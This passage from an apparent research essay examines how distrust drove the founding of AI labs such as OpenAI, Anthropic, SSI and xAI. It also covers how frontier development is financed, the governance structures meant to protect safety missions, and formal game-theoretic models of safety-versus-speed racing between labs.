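Neither theory so far explains why a lab's founding should alarm its rivals. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) describes a similar problem between states. In a security dilemma, many of the steps a state takes to protect itself make others less safe. Before the First World War, Britain needed a strong navy to protect its shipping, but the same ships could seize Germany's colonies and stop its trade. The two countries could fear each other even if neither wanted a war.

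Two mistakes by leaders make the dilemma worse. Because they know their own intentions are peaceful, they do not see that their weapons frighten others. When a rival then arms itself, they take this as proof that it is aggressive, since they believe it had nothing to fear. In 1949 the US Secretary of State, Dean Acheson, told senators that only a country planning aggression had reason to object to the NATO treaty.

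Something like this happened between DeepMind and OpenAI. Hassabis sold his company to Google mainly for compute. Musk and Altman founded OpenAI partly to guard against the consequences of that sale, and Hassabis saw this as a betrayal. Each side could think it was only defending itself. This does not mean that either side was harmless, and Jervis warns against assuming so. British leaders who had learned to worry about needless arms races treated Hitler as an insecure neighbour with limited grievances.

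Jervis thinks the strongest pressure to act comes from the harm a country would suffer if it trusted a rival that then took advantage. A country that could survive being cheated can wait and see. Americans who opposed a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb, then called "the super", thought their country was in that position. Supporters replied, "If we let the Russians get the super first, catastrophe becomes all but certain." Founders who think the first developer of superintelligence will have an unbeatable advantage reason in the same way, so they see even a month's wait as reckless.

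The security dilemma almost disappears when a state can defend itself with something useless for attack, such as a fortress. A research group that studied other companies' models and never trained its own would come close to this, because nobody could mistake it for a competitor. But Amodei argues that safety research needs frontier models, which rules out such a group. Anthropic can also sell the models it builds to study danger, so rivals cannot tell from a model which purpose comes first. SSI tried to separate the two purposes by promising no products, but that would not reassure a rival who fears superintelligence more than lost sales.

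In *Competition Under the Security Dilemma*, Rosato (2026) argues more pessimistically that great powers are always in the dilemma and that it almost always makes them compete. If he is right and companies behave the same way, even a visibly defensive lab would not calm its rivals much. But AI companies in the same country answer to the same courts and legislature, so their government could in principle enforce their promises and remove the fear that one of them will cheat. States such as Britain and Germany have no authority above them that could do this.

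### Belfield on races that did not exist

The security dilemma can arise even when the rival is not competing. Belfield (2022) warned in *Are you really in a race?* that intelligent, well-meaning people had twice sped up a dangerous technology to beat an opponent who was not trying to win.

His first case is the physicist Leo Szilárd, who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933 and kept it secret for six years. In 1939, fearing a German bomb, he and Albert Einstein urged President Roosevelt to act. Germany decided against a large bomb programme in 1942, because it would take too long to affect the war and needed scarce labour and materials, but the American project went on. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist who had helped start Britain's bomb work for fear of Germany, resigned late in 1944 after learning that there was no German programme to deter. He was the only scientist to leave the Manhattan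 Project for that reason.

The second case is the "missile gap". In the late 1950s Ellsberg worked at RAND, a research institute that advised the US Air Force, where he and his colleagues expected the Soviet Union to have hundreds of long-range missiles within a few years. He worked seventy-hour weeks and did not join the pension plan, because he doubted he would live to collect it. In 1961 a new intelligence estimate found four Soviet missiles, against about forty American ones. Belfield estimates that the two mistakes brought forward nuclear weapons by perhaps a decade and the build-up of long-range missiles by about five years.

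Soviet leaders assumed that the United States would cheat on the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons, though it had closed its own programme. Partly because of that assumption, they cheated themselves and built the largest biological weapons programme in history.

Belfield recommends checking that a rival is really racing before joining in, being suspicious of secrecy, and remembering that a race needs the cooperation of experts. He wrote mainly about a future American project launched out of fear of China, not about private labs. *Why policymakers should beware claims of new 'arms races'*, which he wrote with a co-author, similarly warns against building up in response to exaggerated claims about an adversary.

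Readers of Belfield's post objected that he was judging with hindsight and had picked convenient cases. Americans also made the opposite mistake, expecting the Soviet Union to take a decade to build an atomic bomb when it took four years. Belfield agreed that nobody had counted which mistake was more common, and said he had meant to tell a cautionary tale. He also thinks the Manhattan Project scientists were arguably right to begin, given what they knew. His case is stronger against those who continued after they learned the truth.

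The founders of AI labs were partly right about their rivals. DeepMind was trying to build AGI in 2015, as OpenAI's founders believed. Musk probably overestimated how close it was, although a forecast of roughly 10 per cent isn't proved wrong when the event doesn't happen. Anthropic's founders had even less reason to doubt that OpenAI was scaling up, because they had done much of the scaling themselves. Rotblat's lonely resignation is the more useful comparison, because a company with staff and investors can also continue after the fear that led to its founding has gone. Musk, who had urged his colleagues to hurry because of DeepMind, left OpenAI's board in 2018, and the company kept scaling its models without him.

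### xAI, Thinking Machines and later labs

xAI is the clearest case of the pattern outside the three safety-focused labs. In April 2023 Musk told the Fox News presenter Tucker Carlson that OpenAI was training its AI to lie, and that he would start a competitor devoted to finding the truth. He also complained again about Page's attitude to safety. He presented xAI openly as a response to both OpenAI and Google.

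In March 2023, Musk signed an open letter calling on all labs to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. He had incorporated xAI in Nevada about two weeks before the letter appeared. He may have wanted a pause while preparing for the likely case that nobody would agree to one. But in another instance of the security dilemma, OpenAI could see the letter and the new company as an attempt to delay the leader while a latecomer caught up.

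Rivalry continued after the labs were founded. The Straits Times' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk's xAI* (2026) reports that xAI sued over claims that former employees had taken confidential information to OpenAI. A federal judge dismissed the case for good in June 2026. Intel had behaved similarly decades earlier. Klepper and Thompson say it went to great lengths to harass employees who left to start companies, although its own founders had left jobs to start Intel.

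Labs that appeared in 2025 and 2026 fit the pattern much less well. The table lists the reasons the founders of five well-known ones gave publicly for starting them.

| Lab | Public launch | Where founders had worked | Stated reason | Cites distrust of a rival? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking Machines | 2025 | OpenAI | Make advanced AI better understood and easier to adapt | No |
| Periodic Labs | 2025 | OpenAI, Google DeepMind | Build AI that learns from real scientific experiments | No |
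| AMI Labs | 2025 | Meta | Build AI that understands the physical world | No, but rejects Meta's technical direction |
| Humans& | 2026 | Anthropic, xAI, Google | Build AI that helps people work together | No, but rejects rivals' emphasis on autonomous AI |
| Ineffable Intelligence | 2026 | Google DeepMind | Build AI that learns from its own experience, not human text | No |

None of the five labs gave distrust of a rival as the reason for its founding, and two cited a disagreement about what to build. The five are not a random sample of the dozens of labs that researchers have founded recently, and founders who need investors and recruits have good reason to sound positive, so their launch statements may reveal little. When Mira Murati started Thinking Machines in February 2025, for example, the company regretted that knowledge of how to train frontier models was concentrated in a few labs,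 but did not criticise OpenAI's leaders. She later said under oath that Altman had told her something untrue about a safety review, so she had grounds for distrust, though she might have left even if she had trusted him.

AMI Labs is close to a textbook spin-off. Its founder, Yann LeCun, had led Meta's AI research for years and thought that language models would never reach human-level intelligence. In 2025 Meta put Alexandr Wang, whom it had recruited from outside, in charge of its AI work. That autumn LeCun announced he was leaving to pursue the approach he preferred. Klepper and Thompson found that technical disagreements and new bosses from outside the firm preceded many spin-offs, and both can lead people to leave without any fear of catastrophe.

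### Developers with other origins

Some of the strongest competitors did not arise from distrust of another lab's safety. Meta set up its AI research group in 2013, before OpenAI existed, because Mark Zuckerberg wanted the technology for his own products. DeepSeek began in Hangzhou in 2023, when Liang Wenfeng turned part of his hedge fund business, which already owned many chips, to AGI research. Alibaba built its Qwen models inside an existing technology company. Google was working on AI before any of the founders discussed here distrusted it.

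These developers can pay for large models without persuading anyone that a rival is dangerous. Zuckerberg had Meta's advertising revenue, and Liang had his fund's profits and chips. Amodei and Sutskever had neither, so once they decided to found a company, they needed other people's money to keep it at the frontier.

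## What frontier development costs, who pays, and what control the money buys

Amodei and Sutskever needed most of that money for compute. The example training run in the background section takes about 83 million chip-hours, which would cost about $210 million at an illustrative rent of $2.50 an hour. A lab that bought its 100,000 chips instead, at $40,000 each including a share of the building and cabling, would need $4 billion before it could train anything. The research group Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, most of it on experiments and unreleased models.

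Few donors give on that scale, so the lab turns to investors, who want a return. An investor who expects 20 per cent a year for seven years wants about $3.6 billion back for every $1 billion invested. The lab can provide this only by making profits or by persuading later investors that it will, so it needs something to sell. Serving customers takes more chips, and those customers will leave if a rival's next model is better.

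Suppose a lab spends $4 billion developing one generation of models, and each new generation costs three times as much as the last. If the lab has $10 billion in revenue and keeps 40 per cent of it after the cost of serving customers, it has $4 billion towards the $12 billion cost of the next generation and has to raise the other $8 billion. The generation after that costs $36 billion, and the lab would need $90 billion in revenue to pay for it without investors. It could stop and go on selling an older model, but its investors paid for growth. The lab can keep raising money without anyone giving up the mission, because founders who believe they can do good only at the frontier will see each new round of fundraising as part of that mission.

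The sequence is not inevitable, because better methods can make a given level of capability cheaper, and a rich parent company can cover the costs, as Google does for DeepMind. But a new lab has few ways to keep up without following it.

### What Anthropic's accounts show

Anthropic's listing gives outsiders their best view of these costs, because a US share prospectus must include audited annual accounts, though the quarterly figures are normally unaudited. OpenAI and SSI are private, so almost everything known about their finances comes from their own announcements or from leaks.

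In 2025, Anthropic spent $7.3 billion on computing and took in $4.6 billion in revenue, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report quoted by Zvi in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. In the first half of 2026, it spent nearly $9 billion on computing, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic prices blockbuster IPO at US$83 a share* (2026), and had sales of $16 billion, according to a headline on NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* Spending on computing therefore fell from about 160 per cent of revenue to a little over half. Third-quarter revenue was $16.96 billion, 47 per cent more than in the second quarter, but an operating profit of $974 million turned into a loss of $567 million. Anthropic reported annualised revenue of $81 billion at the end of October. This figure scales up a short recent period to a full year, assuming that customers will keep buying at the same rate.

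The net loss of more than $80 billion in the first half is less alarming than it looks, because about $72 billion of it came mostly from convertible notes, loans that can turn into shares. When the company became more valuable, so did the shares it owed to the lenders, and accounting rules treat that increase as a loss even though no cash leaves the company.

Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion by the end of June and still had $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments. Since its founding, it had spent only about $9.4 billion more than customers had paid it. Past training runs had therefore used little of this capital, but it allowed Anthropic to sign very large contracts for future compute.

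Published totals for those contracts differ. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) gives $417 billion in future leases of compute and infrastructure. The *Journal* counted about $450 billion in cloud agreements over seven to ten years. Zvi puts all the commitments at roughly $800 billion, and The Business Times at nearly $900 billion. The leases and cloud agreements add up to about $867 billion, so the two smaller figures may be parts of the larger total. The $120.5 billion through 2029 mentioned in the background section covers a shorter period and probably only some of the suppliers.

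Anthropic cannot cancel most of the cloud agreements. If the payments are spread evenly, they come to $45 billion to $64 billion a year, so Anthropic would still owe $22 billion to $32 billion if it stopped selling its models for six months for safety reasons. It could afford one such pause because it had raised or saved more than $200 billion in all, including about $79 billion before fees from selling 956 million new shares at $83 each in November (Anthropic 2026). Money from investors can therefore make a pause easier or harder, depending on how much of it the lab has already promised to suppliers.

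The public paid $81.3 billion for about 5 per cent of Anthropic in its IPO, including shares sold by existing shareholders. The price of $83 per share valued the company at $1.5 trillion (Oreskovic, *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*, 2026). The previous record for an IPO was SpaceX's $75 billion in June (Financial Express, *Anthropic IPO Listing LIVE Updates*, 2026).

OpenAI's figures are harder to check because they don't come from audited accounts. Altman said in November 2025 that the company had committed about $1.4 trillion over eight years. In February 2026 CNBC reported, citing an unnamed source, that OpenAI was telling investors to expect about $600 billion of spending on compute by 2030. The two numbers may describe different things. OpenAI also announced $110 billion of new investment that month from Amazon, Nvidia and the Japanese group SoftBank, though part of Amazon's money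 depended on later conditions.

### OpenAI from 2017 to 2019

OpenAI ran short of money while it was still a small charity. It spent $7.9 million on cloud computing in 2017, about a quarter of its expenses, in a year when DeepMind's costs came to roughly $440 million. In its 2024 account of the dispute with Musk, OpenAI said its leaders had realised in early 2017 that AGI would take billions of dollars a year. The nonprofit raised less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors, far below the $1 billion in commitments it had announced at its launch. OpenAI wrote this account to defend itself, but Musk's emails from the time show that he also thought donations would not be enough.

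In August 2017 an OpenAI program beat a leading professional at the video game *Dota 2*, played one-on-one. Musk called this "the triggering event" for OpenAI's next step, and the founders began negotiating over a for-profit company. According to OpenAI, Musk wanted a majority of the shares, initial control of the board and to be chief executive. He wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company", though he expected this to change quickly. In September he registered a public benefit corporation for the planned for-profit.

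Sutskever and Brockman replied with the email described earlier, which warned Musk against a structure in which he could become a dictator. Musk answered that he had had enough. He wrote that they could either do something on their own or continue with OpenAI as a nonprofit, and that he would stop funding it until they had committed to staying.

The founders looked at other ways to raise money over the following months. One was to sell a digital currency, which Musk refused to support in January 2018 because he thought it would destroy OpenAI's credibility. A few days later he forwarded a message proposing that OpenAI attach itself to Tesla "as its cash cow", and commented that only Tesla could hope to rival Google. His colleagues did not agree, and he left the board in February. OpenAI's public explanation was that Tesla's own work on AI might create a conflict of interest. That December,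 Musk wrote to his former colleagues that even several hundred million dollars would not be enough:

> "This needs billions per year immediately or forget it."

Musk and the others therefore agreed about the money but fell out over who would be in charge. Their agreement does not prove that Altman had to build the company he did, because OpenAI could have stayed small, published its research and left the largest models to Google. The founders did not consider that a success, because they had set out to reach AGI before Google.

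In March 2019, OpenAI created a "capped-profit" company under the control of the nonprofit. Investors could earn up to a fixed multiple of their investment, and any profit beyond that would go to the nonprofit. Microsoft invested $1 billion that July. OpenAI agreed to run on Microsoft's cloud, so much of the billion would return to Microsoft as payment for computing. Microsoft got no seat on the board, and its licence covered only technology short of AGI. It still gained a good deal of influence, because OpenAI could no longer train a large model without Microsoft.

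### Who paid for Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence

Anthropic's first investors were mostly people who shared its founders' worries. Jaan Tallinn, an early DeepMind investor, led its $124 million round in May 2021. Dustin Moskovitz, whom Altman had once proposed as one of OpenAI's five governors, and Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, also invested.

Anthropic's second round, in April 2022, raised $580 million. Sam Bankman-Fried led it, and about $500 million came from his cryptocurrency businesses. He was then one of the largest donors to effective altruism. His exchange, FTX, collapsed that November, and a jury later convicted him of stealing its customers' money. Amodei has said that Anthropic had given him non-voting shares and kept him off the board, which limited the damage. FTX's administrators sold the stake in 2024 for about $1.3 billion to raise money for creditors.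 The largest buyer belonged to Mubadala, an investment fund owned by the government of Abu Dhabi. Shares that Anthropic had sold to investors who believed in its mission could therefore pass to people with other interests.

Anthropic became less selective about investors as its need for money grew. In March 2024 CNBC reported, citing unnamed sources, that Anthropic had ruled out Saudi Arabia as a buyer for FTX's shares in the company on national security grounds. In July 2025 *Wired* published a memo in which Amodei told staff that Anthropic would seek money from Gulf states. He admitted that this would probably enrich dictators, but thought staying at the frontier would be much harder without their capital. Two months later, Qatar's state investment fund was among Anthropic's investors. The company had relaxed a limit it set a year earlier, though Amodei could argue that nothing important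 had changed because he had wanted to take the money without giving the Gulf states any control.

The largest investments in Anthropic came from cloud companies. Google invested in early 2023 and Amazon that September, and both rent Anthropic the chips it uses to train Claude. Google's parent, Alphabet, now owns nearly 10 per cent of Anthropic and Amazon close to 11 per cent, Financial Express reports. At the offer price, Alphabet's stake was worth about $149 billion and Amazon's about $159 billion. Neither company's shares carry ordinary voting rights.

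SSI has relied on venture capital firms, which accept that most of their investments will fail if a few succeed enormously. In September 2024 it announced that it had raised $1 billion from investors including Andreessen Horowitz and Sequoia. In February 2025 SSI was reportedly discussing a second round of just over $1 billion, but by April the press was reporting $2 billion, at a valuation of $32 billion, with Alphabet and Nvidia among the backers. Excluding Nvidia's investment of July 2026, SSI has therefore raised about $3 billion if the April reports are right, or little more than $2 billion if the February figure is.

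### Suppliers and investors that also compete

The table lists companies that own part of a lab or supply its compute while making AI models of their own. The amounts for Anthropic's cloud contracts come from the *Journal*'s report on Anthropic's draft prospectus. Anthropic has to pay them whether or not it uses the capacity.

| Supplier or investor | Lab | What it provides or owns | How it competes |
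|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet (Google) | Anthropic | Nearly 10% of the shares; $111 billion in cloud contracts | Gemini models |
| Amazon | Anthropic | Close to 11% of the shares; $110 billion in cloud contracts | Nova models; also invests in OpenAI |
| Microsoft | OpenAI | About 27% of the shares in October 2025; cloud computing | Its own MAI models; also sells Anthropic $31 billion of cloud computing |
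| Nvidia | OpenAI, Anthropic, SSI | Chips and investment | Nemotron models, which it gives away |
| SpaceX | Anthropic | Leased computing capacity | Grok models |
| Alphabet (Google) | SSI | Investment and chips | Gemini models |

Google has mixed incentives because it both supplies Anthropic and competes with it. It loses business whenever a company chooses Claude over Gemini, but it gains a tenth of any increase in Anthropic's value and earns rent on the chips it supplies. It has no obvious reason to ruin Anthropic, though it has some reason to favour its own researchers when chips are scarce. Anthropic protects itself from this by buying from several suppliers, which makes it depend on more companies, some of them heavily in debt. Anthropic warned in its prospectus, quoted by The Business Times, that some suppliers rely on outside financing to buy their chips and might deliver capacity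 late or not at all if that financing ran out.

These arrangements also make it harder to see the new labs as a safer alternative to Google. OpenAI began as a counterweight to Google's power but turned to Microsoft, a company of similar size, for computing, and Anthropic turned to Google itself.

### Nonprofit control and the profit cap

The founders and their lawyers tried to take investors' money without giving them control. In OpenAI's first arrangement, a nonprofit board that owed its duty to the mission controlled the company, and a cap limited what investors could earn.

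Formally, nobody could overrule the directors of OpenAI's nonprofit, who chose their own successors. But when they dismissed Altman in November 2023, employees and Microsoft forced them to take him back. The employees were about to sell shares at a high price, so the money OpenAI had raised gave them both a reason and the means to defend him.

Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter of Harvard Law School think such arrangements tend to backfire. *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026) reports their comparison with Ben & Jerry's, the ice cream maker. When Unilever bought it in 2000, Unilever agreed to an independent board that could overrule it to protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 the board decided not to renew the licence of the company's Israeli partner. Boycotts and lawsuits followed, and in 2022 Unilever gave the partner permanent rights to sell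 the ice cream in Israel and the territories it controls, which the board had wanted to prevent. Fried argues that OpenAI's directors also achieved the opposite of their aim, since Altman stayed and several safety researchers left.

Two cases are not much evidence, and the directors' critics disagree about whether the structure failed or the directors handled it badly.

The cap was more unusual. The first investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in, so someone who invested $10 million could receive no more than $1 billion. It mattered only if OpenAI became extraordinarily profitable, which is what its founders expected of AGI. Let V be the value of the company and K the most that everyone with a capped claim could ever receive. The nonprofit would get

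V − K

whenever V was larger than K, and nothing otherwise. If K were $500 billion and AGI made OpenAI worth $5 trillion, $4.5 trillion of that would belong to the nonprofit.

Investors disliked the cap on their returns. They could not outvote the nonprofit's board, but they could make their money conditional on a change in structure, and OpenAI needed that money to stay at the frontier. According to press reports, those who bought into OpenAI in October 2024 could ask for their money back if it had not become a conventional company within two years. SoftBank, which led a larger round in 2025, kept the right to cut its investment sharply unless OpenAI restructured by the end of that year.

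### The restructuring of October 2025

OpenAI's first restructuring proposal, in December 2024, would have taken control of the business away from the nonprofit. Any change had to satisfy the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in the states where OpenAI is based and incorporated. After talks with them and strong public criticism, OpenAI announced in May 2025 that the nonprofit would stay in control. It completed the restructuring that October.

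The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, can appoint and remove every director of the new company, OpenAI Group. The Foundation's safety committee can stop the company from releasing a model. Under the agreements with the two states, the company's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' interests, when deciding on safety and security. If they break those promises, the attorneys general can go to court. State officials can therefore overrule OpenAI in a way they can't overrule Anthropic or SSI, because no charity controls either company.

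According to Gioino, however, nearly every director of the Foundation is also a director of the company, which makes it less likely that one board will stop the other. Fried says Altman chose the current board. He also thinks Altman might ask the attorneys general to relax the agreement if OpenAI had trouble selling its shares at a good price.

The cap disappeared, and in its place the Foundation received about 26 per cent of the company and a right to more shares if the value rises more than tenfold over 15 years. Leaving that right and later dilution aside, the Foundation is worse off than it was under the cap when

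V − K > 0.26 × V

which means whenever V is more than about 1.35 times K. With K at $500 billion, the Foundation does better under the new arrangement if OpenAI is worth less than about $676 billion. If OpenAI becomes worth $5 trillion, it has $1.3 trillion instead of $4.5 trillion. The Foundation is therefore better protected against ordinary success, but it gave up most of its claim on the enormous success for which the founders had designed the cap.

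### *Musk v. OpenAI*

Musk asked a federal court to decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission by becoming a business. In March 2025 the judge refused to block the restructuring while the case went on, so OpenAI completed it before the trial began. On 18 May 2026, the jury found against Musk because he had sued too late.

The time limit for a lawsuit usually starts when the person suing knew, or should have known, about the wrong. Musk himself had negotiated over a for-profit OpenAI in 2017. When the press reported on the capped-profit company in March 2019, he asked Altman to make clear that Musk had no financial interest in it. He did not sue until 2024. He could argue that the real betrayal came later, with Microsoft's much larger investments, but this did not persuade the jury that he had sued in time.

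The verdict does not settle whether a charity may turn itself into something like the present OpenAI. On appeal, Musk would have to overturn the finding on the time limit before a court could consider the mission. The case shows how little a donor can do. Musk gave tens of millions of dollars for a stated purpose, and OpenAI had changed its structure twice by the time a jury heard his complaint.

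### Public benefit corporations

OpenAI Group and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations under Delaware law. In an ordinary company, directors who give up profit for the public good may have to justify the decision as good for shareholders. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) explains that its directors must instead balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people the company affects and its stated purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. NDTV Profit reports that Anthropic has warned investors it might delay or abandon a profitable opportunity for this reason.

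The law permits directors to put safety first but does little to make them. Members of the public cannot sue over the balance directors strike, even if the company's product harms them as a result, although they may have other claims. Only shareholders can enforce the duty, and courts accept almost any informed decision by directors who have no personal interest in it. In a private company, the shareholders who sue must own at least 2 per cent of the shares, which would have been worth about $30 billion at Anthropic's offer price, whereas in a listed company $2 million worth is enough. The listing therefore made it far easier for shareholders to sue Anthropic's directors over the balance, but they are at least as likely to complain that the directors gave safety too much weight as too little.

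A company can also give up its status as a public benefit corporation. CNBC reported in August 2025 that xAI, which started as one in Nevada, had dropped the status by May 2024. At the time, Musk was suing OpenAI for abandoning its own public purpose.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes a second safeguard, an independent body of five people who have no financial stake in the company and choose a growing share of its directors, eventually a majority. The trustees choose their own successors. NDTV Profit points out that they cannot dismiss the chief executive themselves, but the directors they appoint could vote to do so.

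*Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that four of the five places were filled in October 2026. The chair is Neil Shah, who runs a global health charity. The others are Richard Fontaine, a national security specialist, Ben Bernanke, former head of the US central bank, and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. Zvi thinks they look chosen for good governance rather than expertise in AI safety. They could hire expert advisers, but to overrule Amodei on a technical question they would need the confidence to reject the judgment of someone who knows far more about it.

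The Trust's majority on the board is also less secure than it sounds. In early October 2026 it had the right to fill four of the seven seats, but one of those four was vacant. The two Amodeis and an investor elected by shareholders held the other three. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a LessWrong post, explains that the rules then in force let the chief executive break a tie. If the board had split three to three over a dangerous model, Dario Amodei would have decided. In the prospectus, Anthropic promises the Trust a majority of the "authorized" directors, which means a majority of seats but not necessarily of sitting directors. The trustees can protect their majority by filling their seats promptly.

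The more important uncertainty is whether shareholders can overrule the Trust. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argued that shareholders could apparently change or abolish it, and that Anthropic had not published the details. One of Anthropic's outside lawyers had confirmed part of this in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance. The lawyer wrote that a large enough majority of shareholders provided a check on the trustees, and that the required majority would grow over time. But *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, a reading of the company's earlier charter, found that the Trust's special share would exist until the trustees agreed to convert it. In the newer charter, loops also found no way for shareholders to override the Trust, and concluded that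 any such power must be in the unpublished agreement that set up the Trust.

Fried considers the shareholders' power a strength. He told Gioino that trustees who know they can lose their positions will back off when investors strongly object, which makes a fight like the one at OpenAI less likely. That may keep the company stable. But a safety decision that costs investors little will seldom need a trust to defend it. If the trustees give way whenever the cost is high, they will be weakest when a dangerous model is also very profitable.

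The listing gave the founders much of the power that investors might have had. The seven founders together own about 9 per cent of Anthropic, but a special share gives them 50.1 per cent of the votes on most questions, including the election of directors the Trust does not choose. If most of them cannot agree how to use the share, its votes are split in the same proportions as the public shareholders' votes. The share lapses once the group has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. According to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026), directors will then serve overlapping three-year terms, so an outsider would need years to replace the whole board.

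Zvi concludes from the prospectus that the founders can also overrule the Trust if the employees join them. Employees have their own class of shares, with votes on a few special matters, and their number of votes depends mostly on how much of their stock they have pledged to charity. People who give away most of their wealth may care more about the mission than the average shareholder does. But they also chose to work for the Amodeis, and OpenAI's employees showed in 2023 that staff can side strongly with a chief executive against the board.

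The structure protects Anthropic well from investors, since Amazon and Google have no ordinary votes and the public has at most 49.9 per cent. It gives less protection against the founders. In 2017 Sutskever and Brockman refused to give Musk control of OpenAI even temporarily, although he promised to give it up. Anthropic's seven founders share their control, and the Trust can appoint directors they did not choose, so no single founder has the control Musk wanted. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), which carries a *Wall Street Journal* article, reports that the Trust can also stop some of the company's decisions, but calls the Trust opaque. None of this has faced a serious public test, so nobody outside the company knows what would happen if the trustees' directors voted to delay a model that the founders wanted to release.

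### Having no product

SSI's protection was its plan to sell nothing, which is a business plan, not a legal structure. According to Gioino, Fried and Reiter observed that neither Sutskever nor Murati set up a body of guardians when they left OpenAI to start companies. Sutskever had served as such a guardian on OpenAI's board and may have learned from the experience that guardians do not work.

Nobody has a duty to stop SSI from changing its plan. Sutskever said in 2025 that he might release something before superintelligence, and he didn't need approval from a trustee or attorney general. SSI has published little about who controls its shares, so it's unclear whether its investors have the votes to make him sell a product, but they can decline to fund the next purchase of chips. A lab with revenue could pay for at least part of that purchase itself, while SSI needs its investors to fund nearly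 all of it.

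## What formal models say about adding one more lab

Once investors have paid for a new lab's chips, every existing lab has one more rival. Economists and AI researchers have tried to work out the consequences with mathematical models in which a few imaginary companies choose how fast or how carefully to develop AI, taking account of one another. These models are useful for finding out what someone must assume to conclude that an extra lab does harm. They cannot measure how dangerous AI is or how much a real company hurried.

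### Capability, safety and enmity

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagined n teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, which chance sets somewhere between 0 and a maximum µ, with every value equally likely. The team then chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (every precaution). Its score is

c − s

and the team with the highest score finishes first, so precautions cost speed. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

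Every team values a disaster at 0 and its own safe victory at 1. If a rival wins safely, the team gets

1 − e

where e is its enmity. At e = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. This is where distrust enters the model. Sutskever and Brockman's fear that Hassabis could create "an AGI dictatorship" was a fear of an AI that works exactly as its owner wants, and a founder who was sure of that outcome would have an enmity close to 1.

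Suppose nobody knows how capable any team is, their own included. If one team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning in place of a rival is worth s × e to it. But it might have won anyway, with probability 1/n, and in that case its AI is now more likely to fail by ε. The gain and the loss balance at

s = µ / (e × n)

or at full safety if µ is at least e × n. No team can then do better by changing its own choice alone, which economists call a Nash equilibrium.

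Enmity and the number of teams affect the risk here only through their product. With µ = 1 and enmity e = 0.5, two teams take every precaution, while three teams run a 33 per cent risk of disaster. If the third team's arrival also raises everyone's enmity to 0.75, the risk is 56 per cent. A lab founded out of distrust may well increase both the number of teams and the enmity between them.

Armstrong and colleagues also considered what happens if each team knows its own capability, or if every team knows everyone's. With µ = 1, their formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

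| What the teams know | 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 3 teams, e = 0.5 | 4 teams, e = 0.5 | 2 teams, e = 1 | 3 teams, e = 1 | 4 teams, e = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 33% | 50% | 50% | 67% | 75% |
| Only their own | 56% | 63% | 68% | 67% | 75% | 80% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 53% | 61% | 67% | 75% | 80% |

The race is always safest when teams don't know how capable they or their rivals are. A team that knows a rival is close behind has a reason to cut corners, and a team that knows it is weak has little chance of winning without cutting them.

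More teams mean more risk throughout the table, partly because cutting corners helps a team a lot when µ is only 1. When skill matters much more, and each team knows only its own capability, an extra team can make the race safer. With µ = 4 and e = 0.5, the risk is 4.7 per cent for two teams and 3.1 per cent for three. Only weak teams take risks then, and a weak team is less likely to come first out of three than out of two. Even at low µ, the formula gives a slightly lower risk for three teams than for two if enmity is below one seventh, an exception that Armstrong and colleagues do not mention. Another team never lowers the risk if nobody's capability is known, or if everybody's is.

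Enmity does not cover the other common kind of distrust, the belief that a rival is careless. It is easy to add. If a lab would win with safety s and thinks its rival would win with safety q, then winning is better for it than losing by

s − q × (1 − e)

A lab that rates its own safety at 0.9 and its rival's at 0.5 expects to gain 0.4 by winning, even if it has no enmity toward the rival. If both labs were rated at 0.9, each would need an enmity of 0.44 to gain as much. Founders who bear a rival no ill will can therefore have a strong reason to beat it if they think they are more careful, as Anthropic's founders did.

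### Splitting the same resources among more firms

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed, which improves a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which makes catastrophe less likely but slows the firm down. In the model, each firm puts a larger share of its resources into speed as the number of firms grows. Suppose two firms with 50 researchers each assign half of them to safety. If the same 100 people worked for four firms that each assigned a third, the number working on safety would fall from 50 to about 33.

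Above a critical number of firms, they race even though each expects to lose by it. Wioletta Dziuda, who co-wrote the paper, told UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where she teaches, that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had taken part, so the firm may as well try to win. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a firm would lose 100 in a catastrophe and its rivals are already running a 20 per cent risk of one. Staying out is worth −20. If the firm joins, the risk rises to 22 per cent, but the firm gets a one in three chance of a prize of 30 if no catastrophe happens. Joining is worth −22 + 0.78 × 10, or about −14. That is still a loss, but a smaller one than staying out, and every firm can reason the same way. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similar result with the mathematics that investors use to time large projects, and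 calls the conditions in which firms rush into a losing investment the "suicide region".

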